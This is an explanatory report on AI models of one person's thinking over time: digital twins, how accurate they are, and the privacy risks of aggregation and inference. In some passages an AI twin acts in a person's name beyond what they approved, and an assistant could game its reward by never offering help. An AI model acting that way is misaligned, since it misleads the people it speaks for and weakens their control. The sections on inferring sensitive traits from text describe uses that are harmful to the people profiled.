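# Privacy, consent and surveillance when AI models one person's thinking and behaviour over time

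## What does it mean to model one person's thinking over time?

A person-specific model is an AI model that represents or predicts one person, rather than a group or an average user. It is built from data that person has left behind or handed over, such as messages, months of screenshots, location and heart-rate readings, interviews and diaries. Most current versions start from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. With enough data about one person, it can estimate what that person would write, choose or do.

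Some of the vocabulary for modelling a person comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a computer model of a machine, kept up to date with sensor data. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) traces the idea to simulation work in the 1990s and a 2010 NASA definition. It then describes how companies and academics applied the idea to people, in chatbots that imitate the dead and in proposed tools for guessing what treatment a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted.

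### Cognitive digital twins and their neighbours

The most demanding kind of person-specific model is the cognitive digital twin. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) defines it by four properties. It is person-specific, meaning that it purports to represent one individual's cognition and not a population average. It is dynamic, so it updates as the person's behaviour, relationships and goals change. It is cognitive, in that it models something like memory, attention, belief, emotion, judgement, or how easily a given argument would sway the person. And it has operational consequences, because somebody uses its output to simulate, classify, treat or speak for the person. A model that stays on a researcher's disk and guides nobody's actions could meet the first three conditions and still not qualify.

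Real systems will often meet Bonagiri and colleagues' definition of a twin only in part. A clinic might run a single simulation from old records and never update it, or fill gaps in one patient's file with data about similar patients. Bonagiri and colleagues do not count these as full twins, but in their view the same concerns arise as soon as anyone treats the output as a finding about one person's mind, whether or not the vendor calls the system a twin. Their definition also does not require the system to be conscious or to reproduce the person in any deep sense.

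Several familiar products come close to modelling one person's thinking over time. An advertising profile sorts people into segments and ranks adverts to match. A recommender predicts the next click, rating or purchase, usually within one domain, so a film service can learn that a customer likes heist films without estimating why she puts off difficult phone calls. A chatbot with memory comes closest, and the boundary is blurry. It is a convenience while it stores a nut allergy and the name of the user's son, but if it builds up a picture of the user's beliefs, moods and way of deciding, and someone starts to rely on that picture, it has moved towards being a digital twin of the user, even if nobody intended to build one.

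Annoni and colleagues think the name "twin" does harm. It implies strong similarity, and they ask in what respect. It could mean similar output, or similar information and a coherent character across work, family and friendship, or similar inner experience. They find that current systems fail on every reading. One reason they give is that a language model stays fixed after training while the person keeps changing. This objection applies most strongly to a model that is trained once and never updated, and less to systems that add new records every day. Their other main reason is harder to answer. Even a very full archive holds a small fraction of what a person has lived through, and most of it is text, without the thoughts and feelings behind it.

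### An invented case

Lena is a hypothetical claims assessor at an insurance company. Her judgement on hard claims is good, and newer colleagues keep asking her how she would decide. With her agreement, the company records her work for two years, and each day she writes down her reasons for the hard decisions. The aim is to build a model that can answer "what would Lena decide?"

| What the company collects or makes | Kind of data | Who holds it |
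|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of her work computer, with clicks and keystrokes | Behavioural traces | The company |
| Work messages and transcripts of her calls with claimants | Behavioural traces, with other people's words in them | The company |
| Daily notes on hard decisions | Reflective data | The company; Lena keeps a copy |
| Statements that the system derives, such as "distrusts repair estimates without photographs" | Inferred data | The company; Lena does not see them |
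| The finished model | Draws on all of the above | The company, on a software vendor's servers |

Behavioural traces are the records that a person's actions leave. Reflective data is what the person says or writes about their own reasons. An inference is a conclusion that a system draws from either of these, and inferred data is the resulting statement about Lena, which she never supplied.

The company hopes for quicker and more consistent decisions, a training aid, and a way to keep some of Lena's judgement if she leaves. Lena hopes for fewer interruptions, drafts of routine letters, and a record she can use to check whether she treats similar claims alike. Nearly everything in the table is personal data, which under the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR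 is the European Union's general law on how organisations may handle such information.

### From recording to prediction

Recording someone's computer use requires little from them. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) released an open-source recorder that takes screenshots while a person uses a computer. It groups neighbouring clicks, scrolls or keystrokes into bursts and keeps only the screenshots from just before and after each burst. On their test recordings, this cut storage from 295 to 76 megabytes without making the final labels worse.

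Digital phenotyping means estimating a person's mental or behavioural state from phone and wearable data. *Software Reference Architecture for Real-Time Mobile Digital Phenotyping* (Kim, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents an app that ran silently in the background of a Samsung handset and collected ambient sound, screenshots, GPS position and two streams of motion data. On the phone itself, the app reduced these to loudness per minute, a score from 1 to 10 for how positive the text on the screen was, the local weather, and a step count.

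Traces like these record actions without the reasons for them. A log of clicks would show that Lena refused two claims on a Tuesday, but not that she refused one because the photographs did not match the damage and the other because the policy had lapsed. Her notes contain those reasons, which is the argument for collecting reflective data as well.

Psychologists have long gathered something similar with the think-aloud method, in which people voice their thoughts while working on a task. It fell out of favour largely because somebody had to transcribe and code every recording by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps for recordings of 640 people solving arithmetic puzzles aloud.

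Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested how much people's spoken reasons add to models of their choices. In the study, 72 people reasoned aloud before making 19 choices between two risky options. A language model then wrote small programs that might explain each person's choices, working either from the choices alone or from the choices and the spoken reasons. With the reasons, the programs fitted ten choices that were not in the language model's prompt significantly better on average, although only 59.7% of participants showed an improvement. For 69.4% of participants, the best program came from a different family when the reasons were included. Many people who had seemed to compare the two options directly now looked like people who evaluate each option as a whole and then compare them.

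So reasons can change the account of how someone decides, even when the choices are the same. The size of the effect is less certain. The ten test choices also guided the search for better programs, so they were not fully independent of it, though this was true of both conditions. Some of the movement between families may be due to chance in the search. Laboratory gambles are very different from Lena's files, where she writes her reasons for an employer to read.

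Raw screenshots are of little use until they are described in words. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, writes these descriptions. Shaikh and colleagues give it 60 frames at a time, and it returns short captions such as "clicked the Downloads folder". Adding the record of keystrokes and clicks raised the captions' agreement with human labels from 0.60 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The captions still contain a fair number of errors, which carry over into every later stage.

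Captions describe what a person does, and a further step turns them into inferences about the person. The system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) generates sentences about the user from screenshots and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. One example, with a confidence of 0.8, is that the user is writing a particular section of a paper. That inference is harmless and easy to check. But if Lena leaves a water-damage claim open for four minutes without typing because she is on the phone, a system of this type might wrongly store "is unsure about water damage, 0.6".

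There are two main places to store the results. One is a memory, a store of text outside the model. OpenAI's *Chronicle*, an opt-in research preview for its coding assistant Codex, is one example. The software captures the screen, sends selected frames to OpenAI's servers for summarising, and saves the summaries on the user's computer as unencrypted text files that the user can read, edit or delete. The summaries last longer than the screenshots, because Chronicle deletes captures older than six hours while it runs, and OpenAI promises not to keep the screenshots after processing unless the law requires it.

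The other place is the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a person's own material, so that their habits and style become part of those numbers. Nobody can read a sentence about Lena in the weights. Fine-tuning also needs a lot of data and takes time to absorb anything new. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a user who sees a two o'clock meeting on their calendar. A useful model has to take account of that at once, from a single observation.

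For this reason many systems combine the two and rely on retrieval, looking up relevant items in the person's records each time the model produces an answer. LongNAP, which Shaikh and colleagues trained on a month of phone use from 20 people, first guesses what the user is doing, uses that guess to search its memory, and then predicts the user's next actions. In Lena's case, when a new claim came in, the system would fetch the most similar old claims and her notes on them, and the model would produce a decision and perhaps a reason in her style.

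Using a model of a person generates new data that can update it. The newest full example is Coco, a desktop assistant from Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*. Coco watches the screen, keeps a memory of inferred statements about the user, and offers help without waiting for a request. The system counts the timing as right if the user accepts the offer and wrong if the user dismisses it. That rule alone would teach Coco to keep quiet, because it could avoid dismissals by never offering help. So the software also searches the record for moments when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or turned to an AI tool, and treats those as missed chances. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are only potential openings and that the user may not have wanted help.

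Ten people tried Coco for a week. Its score for choosing the right moments, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed chances and unwelcome interruptions, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The trial was small and the skill modest, but it included every stage of the pipeline, most of which can run on a single powerful machine under the user's desk.

### Who builds these models, and why

Makers of AI assistants have the most obvious motive, since users have to explain less to an assistant that already knows the context. Employers want work to carry on after a worker leaves. *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes companies that ask workers to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows for this purpose. Xu Kejia, for example, a Stanford student, joined a Chinese technology company as an intern to write animation scripts and found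 that her real job was to teach an AI to write with a human feel, which was often slower than writing the scripts herself. Lena's arrangement is similar, though politer.

Social scientists want the models for explanation, as Xie and colleagues do, or to stand in for survey respondents and whole publics. Some people model themselves. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, at first to help with drafts. He liked the results so much that he let the bot talk to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026).

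People can also model their own thinking to understand themselves better. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and Hung (2025) had people discuss a personal decision with a conversational agent before making it, then measured how many kinds of consideration each person raised and how fully they developed them. One participant skimmed over many aspects, while another focused on a single one. A log of clicks would not have revealed these habits, and someone who learns about them can try to change them.

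Clinics have perhaps the best reason to model one person over time. A psychiatrist may see a patient once a month, and a relapse, meaning a return or clear worsening of symptoms after a period of recovery, can build up between appointments. Sleep, movement and messaging may change before the patient or anyone else notices. If a phone could detect the change, help could come earlier. *Digital phenotyping and digital monitoring technologies for relapse detection in mental health* (Dormechele, Addo and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 22 studies with about 12,000 participants. Seventeen of the studies reported positive outcomes.

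That count overstates the evidence for the technology. Many of the studies tested whether patients would use an app or stay engaged with it, not whether the data predicted a relapse. Several combined monitoring with treatment, such as therapy exercises or supportive text messages, so any improvement may have had nothing to do with the monitoring. Of the five that Dormechele and colleagues class as predictive algorithms or triage tools, three had positive results. Nearly two-thirds of all the participants were in one trial of a mental health platform for college students. The two studies closest to the original hope looked for signs of coming relapse in the smartphone data of people with schizophrenia, and they had 17 and 61 participants.

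The review acknowledges that the studies share no agreed definition of relapse, that publication bias may have inflated the results, and that the evidence is largely exploratory. It also reports 20 randomised trials, although its own list includes at least three studies with other designs, and it classes three studies as both "positive" and "mixed". Its search ended in December 2024, so it does not cover newer systems. The benefit is plausible and would matter a great deal to the people concerned, but nobody had shown by then that it occurs reliably.

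### Simulating a person and acting as one

Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish two powers that a cognitive digital twin can have, and illustrate each with a hypothetical person. Their example of simulation is Diego, a patient with depression and anxiety whose clinic tries treatments on a model of him before trying them on him. The clinic uses the model to predict whether a blunt message about avoidance would motivate or shame him, and whether involving his family would help. The model never contacts Diego or acts in the outside world, but it can still shape his care because his therapist reads its answers. If Diego objects that involving his family would be harmful, the clinic has to choose between his account and the model's prediction. An institution can also simulate a person without their cooperation by using a shadow twin, a model it has built without the person's knowledge or meaningful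 consent.

Maya is a designer whose twin acts as her. It answers emails, negotiates deadlines and eventually sits in on meetings. This creates a problem for the people it deals with, who may not know whether Maya wrote a message, approved it or never saw it. The twin may stay within its general permission and still promise something she would have questioned. If the promise goes wrong, the provider can blame her data and she can blame the provider. Allaire's bot is a mild, real example, since his staff know they are talking to a bot. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) reports on the prospect of applicants sending a twin to the first interview.

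Many systems will both simulate a person and act in their name, and the step from one to the other can be small. While Lena is on holiday, a colleague asks the model what she would decide about a burst pipe, then makes up his own mind. The model is only simulating Lena, and the colleague is responsible for the result. A month later the company connects the same model to its letter system, and a claimant receives a refusal with Lena's name at the bottom.

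## How well can these models predict a person?

A claimant who gets a refusal with Lena's name on it would presumably want to know how often the model decides as Lena would. Researchers measure this kind of accuracy in two main ways. They record what people do and test whether a model can predict what they do next, or they ask people many questions, hide some of the answers from a model, and test whether it can fill them in. Models score far higher on the questionnaire tests, but they can get many of the answers right without any information about the person.

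### Predicting the next action

The fullest attempt to predict actions is LongNAP, the system trained on people's phone use. Shaikh and colleagues used an existing archive of phone screenshots from 257 adults and picked 20 who had used their phones for at least an hour every day over four weeks in March and April 2021. A vision-language model turned these people's 1.9 million screenshots, covering about 1,800 hours of use, into 359,219 short descriptions of actions. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks, tuned it on the third and tested it on the fourth. Each model had to predict the person's next eight actions from the previous 16.

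LongNAP makes a guess in a stage called "reason to retrieve" and uses it to search its memory. During training, these guesses shrank to about ten words or word fragments and came to resemble search queries, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube". The search returns notes that the model wrote earlier, for instance that this user puts off writing and tends to share out work over Slack. In the "reason to predict" stage, the model uses those notes to revise its guess and lists the user's next actions. For a researcher who has just opened some reviews of a paper, it might predict that they will look at the team's experiment results, then message the co-authors.

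Training needs no human labels, because the software compares each prediction with what the user did next. Another language model scores the match from 0 to 1, where 0.5 roughly means that the prediction has the right activity but some details or the order wrong. Training then makes high-scoring predictions more likely, and the best reasoning from each round goes into the memory.

In the test week, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions reached a score of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues also had the model predict the same moment 20 times and used how closely those predictions agreed as a measure of confidence. In the most confident tenth of cases, 25.9% of predictions reached 0.5.

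These figures are low for anyone who wants a model to use their phone for them, but a person can do thousands of different things next, and the alternatives did worse. LongNAP averaged 0.38. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a commercial model from Google, scored 0.27 with relevant past actions in its prompt, and the small open model that LongNAP is built on scored 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same person's data. Training on the individual also seems to matter. A LongNAP model trained on ten people and tested on five others, with each new person's own history in its memory, averaged about 0.26, while models trained on those five people's own records averaged 0.38. The two tests appear to have used different stretches of data, so the size of that gap is approximate.

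Some people were much easier to predict than others, with scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two highest scores belonged to someone who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, and Gemini had already reached 0.42 for that person. So a high score can reflect a monotonous routine more than insight into the person. Much of Lena's working day would probably be predictable for the same reason, with the hard claims as the exception.

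Shaikh and colleagues suspect that their figures are a lower bound, because the underlying model was small and the money ran out while training was still improving the scores. But the language model that scored predictions during training also scored the final test, which could favour a system trained on its ratings. As a check, two of the researchers compared pairs of predictions themselves and preferred LongNAP's 79% of the time. There is also no ceiling to compare the score with, since a person can't live through the same afternoon twice to show how much their own behaviour would vary.

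### Predicting answers to questions

Researchers can estimate the ceiling on how well a model could predict a person's questionnaire answers by asking that person the same questions twice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults each talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life stories, families, work and politics. The participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's interview into a language model's prompt and instructed it to answer as them.

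People turn out not to agree with themselves all that often. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their General Social Survey answers after two weeks. It seems unfair to mark a model down for missing answers that the person would also have changed, so the researchers adjust for it:

normalised accuracy = the model's accuracy ÷ the person's own test-retest consistency

If a model gets 60% of someone's answers right, and that person gives the same answer to 80% of the questions when asked again two weeks later, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.75 (0.60 divided by 0.80). A score of 1.0 means the model matches the person's first answers as often as the person does two weeks later.

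*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, the interview-based agents scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, 0.80 on the personality test and 0.66 on the economic games. On the General Social Survey, agents that also had survey answers scored 0.86, and agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews. It asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money, over about two and a half hours. A language model then predicted each person's answers to 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgement, from their other answers. Its predictions were 71.7% accurate, while people were 81.7% consistent with their own earlier answers when they repeated the tasks, a ratio of about 0.88.

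Both results have encouraged the idea that a couple of hours with someone is enough to build a fair copy of them.

### Why the baseline decides what a score means

Suppose researchers ask 100 people a yes-or-no question and 70 say yes. When they ask again later, 81% of people repeat their answer. A program that prints "yes" every time is right about the 70 people who said yes and wrong about all 30 who said no, so its normalised accuracy is 0.70 ÷ 0.81, or 0.86. That equals the best score in the earlier version of Park and colleagues' study, although the program uses no information about anyone.

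Real surveys have the same problem. The current version of Park and colleagues' paper reports that giving everyone the sample's most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, while demographic agents are right 60.4% of the time. Dividing both by 79.5% gives about 0.75 and 0.76. So guessing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, is nearly as accurate as the demographic agents.

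The agents' accuracy matters only where it exceeds the baseline of guessing the most common answer. In the current version, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, agents with the interview are right 69.4% of the time, agents with survey answers 69.3%, and agents with both 72.8%. People's own consistency is 20.2 percentage points above the baseline, and the best agents cover 13.5 of those points, or about two-thirds. Demographics cover about a twentieth. This is good evidence that a rich record improves prediction, and it is far more informative than comparing 0.86 with 0.74.

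The results were different for the economic games, which were scored by error on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. People's second round of choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Agents with each person's two-hour life-story interview and survey answers gave 0.29, so the added information did not help to predict what people would do with money.

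Accuracy scores also depend on how a study counts correct answers. Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Random guessing scores 59.2% under that rule, so a twin needs little skill to reach the sixties.

Dividing by test-retest consistency can produce scores above 1.0. If Lena pays a certain kind of borderline claim nine times out of ten, more or less at random, two of her decisions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always pays will agree with her 90% of the time and score 1.10 (0.90 ÷ 0.82). Test-retest consistency is still a sensible yardstick, but a score of 1.0 does not mean that a model has captured everything it could.

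### Falling back on the average

Peng and colleagues (2025) put the Twin-2K-500 approach through a harder test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new preregistered studies, with the analysis fixed in advance, and asked people and their digital twins the same questions. Across 164 outcomes, twins with the full record of about 500 answers scored 0.748, twins with 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the same model with no personal information scored 0.734.

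The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.197. This measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins. A value of 1 means that the twins line up exactly as the people do, and 0 means that there is no relation. Squaring the average suggests that the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the differences between people. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

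A twin can be 75% accurate and still capture little of what distinguishes its human from other people. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 and Lena's is 75, her deviation is 15. Across four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the Peng data, language models predicted the averages fairly well but accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in the deviations. Giving everyone the average human answer scored higher than the language model in all four datasets.

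Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variation in the deviations was stable among people in Twin-2K-500 who had answered the same questions twice, so the deviations are not mostly noise. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. Only a small part was a general habit of answering high or low. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part, while the language model recovered about a tenth. Fine-tuning the models on people's answers made this worse. In the Peng data, the twins' answers became almost as varied as real people's, but the differences between twins did not match the differences between the people they modelled.

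A study that compares only averages can miss poor predictions of individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling all the twins' answers among the participants would leave every average unchanged. In the experiments they analysed, twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about who differed from the average. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with several other models. Accuracy on the Twin-2K-500 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30.

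The twins are also more sensible than the people they model. Asked about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of Toubia and colleagues' participants refused it, compared with 4% of their twins. In another task, the researchers mentioned a high or a low figure before asking how many African countries are in the United Nations. The figure swayed people's guesses, but 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. A model of Lena that replaced her blind spots with textbook reasoning might make better decisions than she does, but not the ones she would make.

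Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to Lena's in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They used people's earlier answers in a long-running Dutch survey to predict their later ones. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly with no personal information, and 53.1% with a profile and the most relevant past answers. Predictions were least accurate for subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns of answers.

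| Study | What the model predicts | With personal data | Comparison | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | General Social Survey, exact answer | 72.8% | 59.3% (most common answer) | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 17 tasks, credit for near misses | 71.7% | 59.2% (random guessing) | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 164 outcomes, credit for near misses | 74.8% | 73.4% (same model, no personal data) | Not measured |
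| Jia and colleagues | Later Dutch survey answers, exact answer | 53.1% | 47.8% (same model, no personal data) | – |

Some evidence is more favourable. Park and colleagues repeated one of the Peng tests and found that agents built from demographic data did agree more with a generic agent (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). Agents built from interviews and surveys agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic agent (64%). Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German household panel, using data collected for other purposes. They reached an accuracy of 78.8% and, with a different model, a correlation of 0.59, three times the correlation in the Peng study.

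The most plausible explanation for the disagreement is that some records bear more closely than others on the questions being predicted. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Kinzinger and Hartmann's hidden questions came from the same panel as the rest of the record. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the model recovered a fair amount about individuals on ten questions about support for policies and almost nothing on 29 others. A personality test and a vocabulary quiz may contain little information about how someone will judge a surgeon's decision.

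This is mildly encouraging for Lena's employer, since old claims are very informative about new ones. But none of these studies tested professional judgement, and adding more data of the same kind seems to help less and less. Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview at random and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire from people's Facebook posts, and found that longer excerpts did not systematically reduce the error. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed near the middle of the scale.

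Some of these results come from older models. Toubia and colleagues' headline figure uses GPT-4.1-mini, and Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Newer models have not always done better. They may have in Park and colleagues' survey results, but when Ahn and colleagues scored predictions on the Peng data, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both captured less about individual differences than GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues found that newer models improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of humans a study needs.

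Lena's employer could run a better test than any of these. Suppose it holds back 200 of her hard claims. Her colleagues' usual decision matches hers on 160 of them, the model's matches on 168, and when she decides the same claims again some months later, she makes the same decision on 180. The model's normalised accuracy is then 0.93 (168/180), compared with 0.89 for her colleagues' usual decision. But the company wanted a model of Lena for the 40 claims where she departs from her colleagues, and the model might match her on only 18 of those.

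### Passing for one person in conversation

Another way to test a model is to ask the person's friends. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adapts Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with hidden players and tries to tell who is who. In its Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats with two unnamed players. One is the judge's friend, called the target, and the other pretends to be that friend. They discuss an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper, for up to ten minutes.

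Thirty people first played without any AI, in groups of three who knew each other well. The judge picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, while guessing at random would give about 15. So even friends are bad at this, at least over ten minutes on a set topic, which makes for a low baseline to compare the AI against.

The researchers then built an AI to impersonate the paper's lead author, using 434,085 messages written over about ten years, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The archive also held the words of 2,949 other people, who had not explicitly agreed to this use. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved. Judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed with a human friend impersonating him, but chose the author in 13 of 20 when it competed with him.

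Neither result differs reliably from chance. A result of 13 out of 20 rounds is compatible with friends identifying the real author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time, so the study is too small to establish whether the AI passes for him. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now old.

The friends' comments are more useful than the scores. The AI had picked up the real author's manner but little of what he and his friends had shared. Some friends who chose the AI mentioned its style, but others found the style overdone, with too many emojis and the phrase "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. The AI did not push back when a friend called it incompetent, though the real author would have. Its instructions to stay on topic may be partly to blame. When the real author mentioned New Orleans, a friend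 recognised the site of a bachelor party they had both attended, but the AI did not respond to the reference.

All the judges had known the author for at least two years. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in a separate study, the Individual Turing Test, imitations did not fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Lena's claimants are strangers, so they would have trouble noticing that a letter was not hers.

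### What errors do to the person

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that errors in a cognitive digital twin are more serious than a bad film recommendation because they misstate someone's reasons, values or capacities, and other people act on those errors.

A model can even predict a person's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about why the person acts that way. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts missed appointments caused by unreliable transport but attributes them to low motivation. The system would score well on accuracy because the patient does miss the appointments. Similarly, Lena might ask for extra photographs mainly in the months when her manager audits the team. The model could predict every request and still wrongly describe her as distrustful, and someone would have to ask her to find the mistake because no accuracy score would reveal it.

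People change, and regular updates only partly solve this, because a model that keeps learning can drift away from the person as unrepresentative data accumulates. Telling a model that circumstances have changed may not help much. When Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers from different stages of the pandemic, adding the date or an account of current events made almost no difference for most models. The usual ceiling on accuracy, based on how consistently people repeat their answers after two weeks, does not show how consistent they will be over two years. If Lena grows stricter about water damage in her second year, a system that looks up similar old claims will keep finding her earlier, more lenient decisions.

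Some predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. In Bonagiri and colleagues' example, a system predicts that Diego, the patient in their simulated clinic, will drop out of therapy. His clinicians become guarded, he trusts them less, and he drops out. Or a system infers that Maya, whose twin writes her emails, likes a conciliatory tone. It softens her messages, which leads colleagues to see her as conciliatory and becomes new evidence about her. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a user who habitually procrastinates and gets an assistant that helps them do it. They have released a demonstration assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. With such an assistant, some of what the user "did next" is the model's work, so checking predictions against the record is no longer an independent test. The same would happen with Lena if the system drafted her decisions and she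 signed them on a busy afternoon.

The last danger is that people start to trust the model over the person about what that person thinks, which Bonagiri and colleagues call an epistemic authority shift. Diego's therapist might read his disagreement with the model as a symptom it predicted, when the disagreement should be a reason to correct the model. The person can also defer to the model and avoid things because it marked them as risky.

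Sometimes the model will be right. People misremember and flatter themselves, and Lena agreed to the recording partly to check whether she treats similar claims alike. But suppose she says she would have paid a claim and the model predicts that she would have refused it. Her manager has to weigh her word against two years of records and a score of 0.93. That score comes mostly from claims that any assessor would decide the same way, but a dispute is more likely to concern an unusual claim, where the model is least reliable. Lena cannot easily challenge the prediction, because the company does not show her what the system has inferred about her.

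## What do they expose about a person and about others?

The system derived the statement "distrusts repair estimates without photographs" by comparing many of Lena's notes and decisions. The statement itself appears nowhere in her records. A person-specific model can reveal more than any of its source records, partly because it combines records that nobody would otherwise read together. Records that are harmless separately can be revealing in combination, an effect privacy scholars call aggregation. The language model can also use general knowledge about jobs, illnesses, places and turns of phrase to infer traits the person never mentioned. The same abilities can help to identify people in records whose names have been removed, which researchers call re-identification.

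### From Lena's records to a secret

Suppose the records from Lena's second year contain three details. In March and again in June, she blocks out the first hour of the day on several mornings within a fortnight. In a note on a broken fridge, she accepts a high figure for spoiled hormone injections and writes that the price is right for that brand. A screenshot shows the company's parental leave policy open in her browser. Each could have an ordinary explanation. She might have had dental work, assessors learn the prices of unusual items, and a colleague might have asked her about leave. Together they suggest that Lena is having fertility treatment, which she has told nobody at work.

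The company's system could reach that conclusion in stages. The vision-language model captions the screenshot as "viewed parental leave policy". The system then turns captions, calendar entries and notes into statements about Lena, such as "knows current prices of fertility drugs, 0.7". Months later, a manager asks whether Lena would want a nine-month project abroad. The system looks up the relevant information and answers that she would probably decline, because she may be having fertility treatment.

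In an invented example, 2% of women of Lena's age at the company are having such treatment. The cluster of early appointments is five times as common among them as among the others, knowledge of the price is ten times as common, and a visit to the policy page is four times as common. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine evidence, multiplies the odds by each of these ratios. The odds start at 2 to 98. Any single clue raises the probability to between 8% and 17%, so treatment is still unlikely. All three together multiply the odds by 200, to about 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent apart from their link to the treatment. Real clues usually overlap, so 80% is probably too high, but combining them still raises the probability.

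A model can infer personal details from very little text. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to help write a short email requesting sick leave. From that request alone, a model can plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager, and something about her health.

### What ordinary text gives away

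Serious research on this began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The study gave nine language models 520 public Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including location, income, age and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the right answer was among its top three guesses about 95% of the time. GPT-4 placed one commenter in Melbourne based on a complaint about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The models could still infer many of the attributes after commercial anonymisation software had processed the text.

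The researchers in that study labelled the profiles themselves by reading them and sometimes searching the web. So the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong about some of the profiles. More worryingly, the models needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that the human labellers did.

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) let a group of cooperating AI agents note anything personal they could find, instead of using the fixed list of eight attributes. From the posts of 250 very active Reddit users, the agents inferred an average of 86 attributes per person. More than half concerned sensitive matters such as health, family and relationships. One user wondered whether a small sports car would have enough room, which was a clue to their height. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an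 explicit identifier such as a name.

On invented profiles with known answers, the same system running on GPT-5 got between 78.9% (income) and 97.5% (occupation) of answers right. The earlier one-step method, on the same model, got between 68.4% and 93.2% right. Du and colleagues also found that users who disclosed sensitive things tended to hold back identifying details, and vice versa, so people do seem to protect themselves, but only one post at a time.

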